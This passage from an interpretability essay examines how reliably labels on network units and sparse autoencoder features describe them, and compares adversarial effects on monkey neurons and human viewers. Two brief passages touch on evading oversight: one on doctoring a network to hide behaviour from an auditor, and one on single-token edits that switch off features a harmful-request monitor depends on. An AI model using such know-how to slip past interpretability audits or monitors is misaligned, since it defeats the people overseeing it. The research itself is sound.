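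Someone who wanted to hide a network's behaviour from an auditor could try this, but the result is not evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues tested an ordinary Inception-V1, using its last layer, where the right label for each unit is already known. In each earlier layer, they compared the activations from a category's visualisation with those from photographs of the same category. On their scale, two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0. A visualisation of a cat therefore activates the "cat" unit largely by a different route from a photograph of a cat.

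The label "cat" was correct in this experiment, but the visualisation did not explain how the network recognises cats in photographs. The experiment tested only last-layer units, so it is weaker evidence about units in the middle of the network, like 4b:409.

A visualisation approximates the input that activates a unit most, and a function's maximum gives very little information about its other values. Suppose a visualisation may set each of the averaging unit's weak values anywhere from −5 to 5. The unit's activation is highest when they are all 5 and lowest when they are all −5. A second unit gives a weight of 0.9 to the first weak value and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 9,999. Its activations are highest and lowest at the same two inputs and have the same values there, so the two units' visualisations are identical. But on ordinary inputs the averaging unit is right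 about dogs 99.87% of the time, and the second unit only 51.3% of the time, because it mostly follows a single weak value.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that neural networks in general have this problem. Given only the two extreme inputs and their activations, nobody can guarantee a better prediction for a new input than the midpoint between the two activations, or even a correct answer about which of the two the new activation will be closer to. The proof does not establish how often visualisations are right in practice, and Geirhos and colleagues still recommend them for forming hypotheses, though not for confirming them.

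For this failure, the evidence favours describing weights and connections. The weights easily distinguish the two units and would also reveal the component added to the doctored network. Checking the label on photographs also helps, since it supports a label limited to photographs like the ones checked.

### One neuron, three meanings

Checking a label on natural inputs can also mislead, because the inputs that activate a unit most can share a different pattern in each dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found this in a language model, BERT, which turns a sentence into 768 activations in its last layer. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 of that layer differed between collections of text. Those from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date.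 In those from novels, people pulled documents, a business card and a walkie-talkie out of pockets and cases.

Someone who searched only one collection would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it. Neuron 221 was not unusual. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
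|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Randomly chosen sentences | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections. The second row is relevant to the earlier disagreement between Szegedy and colleagues, who found random directions as meaningful as neurons, and Bau and colleagues, who did not. In BERT, the sentences that most strongly activate almost any direction share a theme, so finding a theme for a unit is very weak evidence that the unit has a meaning.

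Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The collections also occupy separate regions, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. Ten sentences are also a tiny sample of a neuron's behaviour, given that the Quora collection has 164,246 questions.

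Some patterns did hold more widely. For 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency within one collection rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation. For 7.4% of pairs, it did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Neuron 221 may therefore have a general label that nobody has found. Until someone finds one, the evidence supports a label with a stated range, such as "among questions on Quora, most active for those about songs". Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several data sets, which would also show where its range ends.

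Labels for image units carry the same risk. A label based on ImageNet photographs describes only how the unit responds to those photographs. ImageNet includes a hundred breeds of dog, so a unit that responds to both dogs and cars will look like a dog unit.

### Units that respond to the written word

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), led by Gabriel Goh, describes units in CLIP that respond to a subject in several forms. CLIP is an OpenAI network trained on pictures paired with text. OpenAI says these units generalise "across the literal and the iconic", so a symbol or a written word can activate a unit as the thing itself does. The Decoder reports that several dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activated a finance unit, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. CLIP also classified an apple as an iPod when a handwritten note saying "iPod" was attached to it.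 The paper includes a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

"Detects iPods" would be the wrong label for a unit that responds the same way to the written word and the object. Unlike the dog-and-car unit, though, this one probably does have a single label, because the word and the object are about the same thing. "iPods, pictured or named" covers more pictures than "iPods" but is more precise about what counts. The finance unit arguably responded correctly, since dollar signs do have to do with finance. The mistake came later, when the network used the unit's activity to decide what kind of object was in the picture.

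A better relational label would fix this. A list of weights wouldn't show what a dollar sign and a bank have in common, because that connection exists only among people who use money. A label with a stated range would also work. "Detects iPods in photographs without writing" may well be true, but it leaves out the most useful fact about the unit. The evidence is a set of striking examples, not a count, so it doesn't show how often words outweigh objects. OpenAI calls the difference between CLIP and other networks a matter of degree.

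### Automatic labels, and two ways they can be wrong

A large network has too many units for people to label by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons of the older language model GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They found that 64% of the words and phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the explanation.

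| Label | Active, as the label predicts | Inactive, though the label fits | Active, though the label does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | Wednesday | Thursday | A sentence about Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | A sentence about improving a website |
| Colour words | Violet and pink | Magenta | A sentence about opening a bakery |
| Reflexive pronouns | Themselves | Herself | A sentence about turning a doorknob |

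These labels have some value. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, the score combining both kinds of error was zero, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs. But the high scores used to select the neurons did not reveal the errors.

The reason is that each score used only ten passages, the five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only for "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it. The label therefore gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, even though it is wrong for about half of the cases it covers.

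The scores used to test unit labels differ in which errors they detect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether a score falls when a concept's annotations omit correct cases or include incorrect ones. On the last layer of a place classifier, the overlap score used by Bau and colleagues fell 99% of the time for incorrect additions but only 57% of the time for omissions. Accuracy never fell for omissions. The correlation between activation and concept fell 99% of the time for both.

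The two kinds of error in Huang and colleagues' table require different changes to the label. If a "days of the week" neuron is inactive for Thursday, a more specific label might fit. If it is also active in a sentence about Philadelphia, the more specific label needs an addition, and the neuron may have no single label. Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on groups of neurons with similar explanations. It reached a combined score of 0.73 with 16 such neurons, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons. This suggests that the information about days or colours is spread over many neurons, in which case no label for one of them will be very accurate. The scores of 0.8 do support a label with a stated range, which has to cover activation strength as well as kind of text, such as "accounts for most of this neuron's strongest activations in text like its training data".

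Newer methods for image units have improved on this. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a method that generates pictures of the proposed concept and checks whether they activate the neuron. Its labels for a classifier of places scored 84% on the paper's measure of how often such pictures activate the neuron, compared with 57% and 47% for two earlier methods. For a classifier of satellite pictures, the three scores dropped to 75%, 43% and 37%. The test itself may account for some of that drop, because the generated pictures looked quite unlike aerial views.

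One neuron in that work, number 39 in a ResNet-50, responds mainly to cats' eyes, and removing it mostly harms accuracy on the cat categories. Both the region that activates the neuron and the effect of removing it fit "cat's eyes", which is good support for such a fine-grained label. *LINE* (2026) uses a related test, in which an image editor removes only the labelled object from a photograph. If a "dog" neuron stays active without the dog, it was responding to something else in the scene, such as the sofa or the lawn. The editor sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves flaws in the picture, which makes some results hard to interpret. The method's labels also tend to be more specific than those of earlier methods, such as "hen" instead of "chicken".

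### Sparse autoencoder features and similar text

Because neurons often have several triggers, many researchers now label features, the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of directions. They hoped each feature would need only one label.

Labels are based on the text that activates a feature, so they don't account for text that should activate it but doesn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages similar to those that activate a feature, without showing it the feature's label, and counted how many activated the feature. In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, 1,347 of the features they tested had labels with very high scores. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

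Tian and colleagues tested features without using labels, so they could tell a bad label from an erratic unit. Human judges, who didn't know which of the passages they were judging had activated a feature, found 79% of those that failed to activate it indistinguishable from its activating passages. They said the same of 83% of those that did activate it. A better label would not have helped with these features, because people could see no difference for it to describe.

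About 6% is a small share, but the test probably makes the features look more reliable than they are. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that needed a long stretch of context, which removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. The average share of new passages that activated a given feature also fell with dictionary size, from 92–94% in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 85–87% in dictionaries of a million.

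One known cause is absorption, in which a feature for mathematics, for example, may stay inactive on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead. *DECODE* (2026) notes that checking one feature at a time misses this, since each feature looks fine in isolation. The label "mathematics" is then only partly right, and a more specific label doesn't fix it, because the exceptions depend on which other features the dictionary contains. The description has to mention those other features, which makes it a description of connections.

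Some features make sense only as a group. Olah and colleagues' curve detectors form a family whose members each detect a different angle and together cover the full circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that many concepts are arranged along such continuous shapes. A dictionary can divide a shape into pieces in many equally valid ways, and a researcher who inspects one piece may find no meaning in it or imagine a false one. The label then applies to the whole family, and each member has at most a position within it.

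### Small changes to a sentence

Features can also fail when the text changes very slightly. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed one token (a word or part of a word) in short sentences and recorded which features stayed active. They replaced the token with either an ordinary synonym or one they had found by searching for replacements that disrupted the features. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

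| Change to one token | Most active features that remain among the most active | Selected single features that it switches off |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym | 69% | 0% |
| A replacement chosen to disrupt the features | 20–30% | About 90% |

Replacing a word with a synonym changed nearly a third of the features on the list but didn't switch off any of the selected ones, which had the strongest activations. The labels of strongly active features therefore held up under ordinary rewording, but a list of all the active features was a poor summary of the sentence.

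The other row is harder to interpret, because altering one token in ten is a much bigger change than the 0.007 per pixel that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, and a single word can change what a sentence is about. Li and colleagues checked whether the subject had changed by applying simple classifiers to the language model's own activations. These classifiers still detected the subject of the altered sentences, for instance that a request was harmful, and missed it at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. The altered sentences had therefore mostly kept their subject, but the features no longer indicated it.

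The result supports labels that state the range in which they hold. For example, "active for requests like this, in text that nobody has altered to avoid it" would be consistent with both rows. A researcher who explores ordinary documents can accept that limit, but someone who monitors a model for harmful requests can't, because the people most likely to make such requests have a reason to alter their text to avoid detection.

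### New kinds of data

Labels get more mixed results on new data, and they fail in different ways. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looks for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. Some features did so across quite different data sets, but the standard search method missed them, so the feature that looked best on the first data set was the wrong one to label.

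*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) considers two explanations for why classifiers built from a few features fail on shifted data. The features might follow shortcuts, or they might track the intended concept on the original data but not on the new data. Removing features whose labels suggested a shortcut helped, but the paper concludes that shortcuts were not the main cause. Feature 122774, for example, did not carry over to the new data. Its label needed to state the range of data it applies to, not describe the concept in more detail.

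Another option is to rewrite the label for each data set. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares this with keeping labels fixed. For a language model with 70 billion parameters, the fixed labels did about equally well on three quite different collections of text. With new labels, the features worked best on chat conversations, the kind of text the autoencoder was trained on. The fixed-label result is the most encouraging of the group for using one label across data sets, and it shows that labels don't always fail on unfamiliar data.

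*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports tests on Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten categories. A simple classifier trained on the network's original activations got a combined score of 0.998 for recognising the categories, while the best combinations of features from two types of autoencoder got 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from the correct answers. A feature may also make few false alarms because it stays inactive on unfamiliar pictures, yet still miss many examples of what its label names.

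A feature's label may be a clue to whether the feature can be trusted. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares stable features, which reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, with unstable ones, which don't. It finds the word "substring" in 38.9% of the labels of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A label like "words that contain *coff*", which would cover both words in the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), is intrinsic because it mentions only the input. Such labels are short and easy to check, but in this count they are more common among unstable features.

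### What the network does with the unit

The tests so far measure when a unit is active. They don't show whether the network uses it, which is a separate question, as removing neuron 39 showed. Huang and colleagues tested this with prompts like "The year after 2000 is". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it would have for a different year should change the network's answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons worked this way, even those with the best-scoring explanations.

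Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran a similar check on autoencoder features, removing the same feature in many contexts and recording how the model's scores for the next word changed. Few features had a consistent effect, and some with clear labels had weak or unexpected effects. A label for what activates a feature therefore can't also serve as a label for what the feature does, and each needs its own test.

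A label that passes both tests may still be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives an example with three values inside a network. The first differs between two inputs, but later layers don't use it. The second can change the output but is normally inactive. The third carries the difference that the network uses. If a researcher copies information from the first value into the second, the output changes as the label predicts, even though the unaltered network never uses that route. Only tracing the connections in the unaltered network would reveal the mistake.

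Olah and colleagues' dog-head circuit is such a trace. It explains one distal label, "dog head", in terms of others, such as "eyes", "snout" and "fur", so its description of weights and connections leaves those other labels to be explained.

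## Whether human and monkey vision show the same gap

Neuroscientists label brain cells much as interpretability researchers label units. In the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects, they have reported neurons that respond to faces, hands or particular objects. If a small, designed change to a picture made a "face" neuron respond strongly when there was no face, the argument for describing a classifier's unit by its function would apply to the neuron too, and neuroscientists would have to give up the label "face". If such changes also mislead people, the same reasoning would stop us from saying that human vision detects dogs.

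Some people will think the argument must be wrong because it would also count against labels like "dog" in theories of human vision. This isn't a problem for Egan, who already treats such labels as commentary in those theories. It is a problem for anyone who would drop "dog" for a classifier because of adversarial examples but keep it for a person. How serious the problem is depends on how monkeys and people respond to altered pictures.

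### Attacking neurons in a monkey's brain

Attackers normally work from a network's weights, and nobody has the equivalent for a brain. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex and fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to predict each site's response to a picture. They searched this model for small changes that should move a site's response as far as possible, then showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each. Every day they refitted the model to the new recordings and switched to new pictures. The effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7 times between the second and sixth days, so a better model would probably find more effective changes, and the final figures are a lower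 bound.

Sensitivity here is how far a response moves, divided by its ordinary spread over unaltered pictures. The averaging unit would score about 1.9 when an attacker shifts every weak value by 0.06, because its ordinary spread is about 0.032. Units near the end of a standard ResNet-50 moved by more than ten times their ordinary spread on average. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than those units, but the corresponding units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive still. On this measure, the gap between the standard network and the monkey is due to ordinary training rather than to its being a network.

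Guo and colleagues also tested the labels by finding which of ImageNet's 1,000 categories each site responded to most and least, then altering pictures from the least preferred category. An average total change of 4.0 made a site respond to these pictures as strongly as to its preferred category. For one site, whose least preferred category was dogs, 2.5 was enough. The change that made the network classify the panda as a gibbon was about 2.7 on the same scale. With a change of 10, the sites fired 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred categories, and the altered pictures usually didn't look like those categories.

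This result is the closest biological counterpart to a "dog" unit that responds to an altered cat. Guo and colleagues conclude that a neuron's category preference is not "a locally stable functional property", and that concepts such as "object detector" are insufficient for understanding this part of the brain. Neuroscientists had already stopped regarding these neurons as pure detectors, though, so the result mostly counts against a weaker description, the ranking of categories a neuron prefers. That ranking still correctly summarizes how the sites respond to ordinary photographs.

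The evidence on "face" itself is less direct. Yuan and colleagues fitted a network to face-selective neurons in monkeys and used it to alter pictures towards another category, such as a human face towards "monkey". Both monkeys and people shifted their answers as the network predicted. But Guo and colleagues point out that the alterations to the pictures had a total size between 21 and 43, large enough for anyone to see.

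### A spider that looks like a snake for 63 milliseconds

A person's answer is more comparable to a classifier's output than a single neuron's response is. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, looked for changes to pictures that would mislead people as well as networks. A change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one, so they searched for changes that worked on ten networks at once. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does.

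Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of noise, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The alterations were visible, changing each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255, about 18 times the change to the panda. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, and 22 were less accurate than on the control. Averaged over all three pairs of categories, the designed changes raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control.

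The changes steered people's answers as well as making the pictures harder to recognise. Lower accuracy could have come from the pictures being harder to recognise, so it isn't enough to show steering. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the targeted animal more often than they would have by chance.

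These changes were large by the standards of the field. Guo and colleagues put their total size at 48.7, and cite an argument that above 20 an attacker can fool people by pasting another object into the picture. With no time limit, people generally named the altered pictures correctly, including a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake. We would say that the hurried viewers could recognise spiders but made a mistake, which they corrected with a longer look.

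### Two omelettes, one slightly more like a cat

Smaller changes have an effect even when people can look for as long as they like. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, altered photographs by 2 to 16 steps out of 255. In their most careful experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, one altered towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to pick the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks and more like a truck in others. Someone who always chose the sharper version would pick the same one for both questions and be right only half the time.

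People were sometimes asked an odd question, such as which of two pictures of an omelette is more like a cat, but they chose the predicted version more often than chance at every size of change. At the smallest size, which is close to that of the change to the panda, they chose it on 52% of trials. A network that had played no part in designing the changes chose it on 85.3%. If we treat each choice as either a random guess or decided by the alteration, the alteration decided about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

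Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overlap to a sensitivity that people and networks share to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. The overlap bears on whether perturbations exploit patterns in the world or accidents inside a network. A person has not learned from ImageNet and shares no weights with a classifier, so a purely accidental fault in one classifier should not influence which omelette that person thinks looks more like a cat. At least part of such a perturbation therefore probably corresponds to something a relational label could name. The effect on people is so small, though, that much of a perturbation may not affect them at all.

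People also preferred versions made with self-attention networks, a newer design that can compare distant parts of a picture directly, to versions made with older convolutional networks. The changes from the self-attention networks followed edges in the photographs more closely, but this difference correlated only weakly with people's preferences (0.16).

### Looking like a bagel and looking to be one

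In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) asked people to guess which label a network had given an image. Many of the images were abstract patterns, such as a golden blob that a network called a bagel, or looked like television static, rather than being altered photographs. Across eight experiments, people matched the network more often than chance, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that intuition is a reliable guide to what a network will answer.

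Zhou and Firestone (2019) mostly reported how many people did better than chance, which was 88% when each person chose among 48 labels. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) object that a person could count towards this figure by matching the network on just 2 of 48 images. By the same method, 45% of blindfolded people would have counted as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people matched the network.

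| Images | What people chose between | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | The network's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | The network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Television static | Eight images, to match one label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 16% | 11% |
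| Photographs with a small altered patch | The network's label and a random one | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | The network's label and a random one | 60% | 50% |

Even this modest agreement between people and the network depended on the alternatives offered. For ten patterns, Dujmović and colleagues chose the alternatives instead of drawing them at random. One of these patterns contained a bright orange curve, and the network classified it as a volcano. The other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement across the ten patterns was 28.5%, compared with 49.8% for random alternatives and 25% for chance. The network was more than 99% confident in its label for each pattern with all 1,000 categories available. The researchers conclude that people and current networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways.

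Zhou and Firestone allow that people and networks may differ in another way. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, but a classifier has to choose a label from its list. Its answer of "bagel" may therefore mean only that the golden blob looks more like a bagel than like anything else on the list. In one experiment, the researchers stopped mentioning the network and asked people "What is this?", with the same 48 labels. Agreement was practically the same, at 10%, so people who have to pick a label from a list seem to do what the network does.

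This suggests relabeling the unit as a detector of things that look like dogs. Its response to a dog-shaped cloud would then be correct, and the label would still refer to dogs. The label is less useful for subtle changes. Nobody thinks the altered panda looks like a gibbon, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see a gibbon in it even if they had to choose. For the averaging unit, we would have to say that an input with raised weak values "looks like a dog to this unit", and we could find out which inputs look that way only by computing the unit's activation.

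### What a system can do and what a test lets it do

Firestone applies the older distinction between competence and performance, from linguistics and psychology, to comparisons of people and machines. A system may have an ability that a test prevents it from showing. Veerabadran and colleagues use this point to suggest that some differences between human and machine vision may come from constraints on performance rather than from what each system knows.

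The distinction applies to both networks and people. A network with no option to answer "none of these" may look more confused by television static than it is. A person may seem immune to the perturbation added to the panda image only because the human eye can't detect it. Zhou and Firestone suggest the latter, adding that the change is often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when someone changes an object's colour or pose, which people see clearly and ignore.

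The monkey recordings are further evidence that the eye alone doesn't explain why people miss such small changes. When people saw an original picture and a version with a total change of 1 in quick succession, they correctly judged whether the two were identical only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the monkey's neurons responded to changes of that size. If human brains are similar in this respect, information about the change gets well past the eye, and later processing either discards it or gives more weight to the rest of the picture.

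Elsayed and colleagues showed people their pictures only briefly, partly to limit the brain's use of feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. The networks they attacked have no feedback and give the same answer to the same picture however often they process it. A person with more time can look again, notice the legs and change "snake" to "spider". On Buckner's account, the content of a response depends on how the system would correct itself, so the person's ability to do this is a reason to say that the hurried response was about spiders and snakes all along. There is no such reason in the case of a frozen classifier, because it does not correct itself.

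### Whether the definition settles the matter

Buckner says that adversarial attacks are by definition those that change a machine's classification but not a human's. Facchin says that people, except viewers under time pressure, are "immune" to the errors these attacks cause, and argues that this difference needs explaining. On Buckner's definition it needs no explanation, because an altered picture of a spider that people also mistook for a snake would not count as an adversarial example.

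Elsayed and colleagues reject that definition because it would make adversarial examples for people impossible. They define adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake, and give the example of a program that identifies prime numbers, whose answers are right or wrong whatever people think. Mistakes are harder to define for pictures, so they counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label a person had given the unaltered picture. They assumed that their changes were too small to alter the true category. This standard allows a hurried viewer to be wrong, but not unhurried viewers as a group. They acknowledge that anyone trying to fool people who have unlimited time will need a better standard than human labels.

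For photographs, one candidate for the correct label is whatever was in front of the camera. By this standard, a slightly altered photograph of a spider is still a photograph of a spider, so everyone who sees it could say "snake" and be wrong. The standard would stop making sense for changes so large that the result is effectively a new picture, and people would have to decide how large that is.

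Guo and colleagues' measure avoids most of this difficulty because it records how much a response changes and requires no correct answer. Their results are therefore better evidence about the objection than any claim that people are immune. The results show that single neurons and single units are similarly sensitive, but neither the definition nor the recordings show whether the same is true of a whole person and a whole classifier.

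### What would favour each conclusion

If the cases are alike, we could conclude that we can keep distal labels in both. We already describe the hurried viewer's "snake" as a mistake about a spider, so we should describe the unit's response to an altered cat as a mistake about a cat. Or we could conclude that the labels are provisional in both, and that "prefers faces" and "detects dogs" summarize responses to ordinary photographs until we have better descriptions.

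The second conclusion currently has more support for single neurons and units, since a small change can make almost any recorded site prefer something else. The first has more support for people, who rarely make errors under small changes and correct many of the errors they make in a hurry. The behavioural comparison is uneven, though, because the attack on the monkey's neurons improved over days of recordings from those same neurons, whereas people have mostly faced changes designed for networks. The gap between 4% and 71% may partly reflect a weaker attack, so it is too early to say whether people and classifiers differ in degree or in kind.

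Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why monkeys seem to see reliably even though their neurons are so sensitive. The monkeys' vision may be less reliable than it seems, or some unknown process may correct the errors of single neurons. Researchers could test this by altering a picture of a cat to drive one "dog" site, then recording many other sites while the monkey reports which animal it sees. If the monkey still answers correctly and the other sites together still indicate a cat, it would make sense to keep the site's "dog" label and call its response an error. A similar result in the layer around a classifier's "dog" unit would support keeping that unit's label too.

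The labels on the monkey's site and the classifier's unit would look equally provisional if two conditions held for both. The monkey's answer would have to follow the site's altered response, and the classifier's answer would have to follow its unit's. A short description of a pattern in the image would also have to predict the responses of each to ordinary and altered pictures better than any category did.

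A third result would defeat the objection itself. Researchers could attack people's answers as Guo and colleagues attacked neurons, by fitting a model to each person's choices, using it to design new changes to the images, and refitting it every day. People would have unlimited time to look, and an answer would be correct if it matched what was in front of the camera. If people still named the right animal after changes that reverse the answers of the best classifiers, someone could drop "dog" from the description of a classifier and still keep it in the description of a person.
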